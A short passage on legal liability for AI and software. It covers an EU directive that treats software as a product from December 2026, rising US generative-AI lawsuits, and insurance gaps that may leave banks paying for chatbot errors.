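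Liability law may push companies harder than these rules do. A new directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for injuries caused by defects. It applies to products sold in the European Union from 9 December 2026. A court can presume a likely defect if the technology is too complex for an injured patient to prove it, and a record of formal checks could help the maker rebut that presumption. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan. In the United States, lawsuits over generative AI increased almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a report that American Banker cites, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in cover. A bank may therefore have to pay for its chatbot's expensive mistakes itself.
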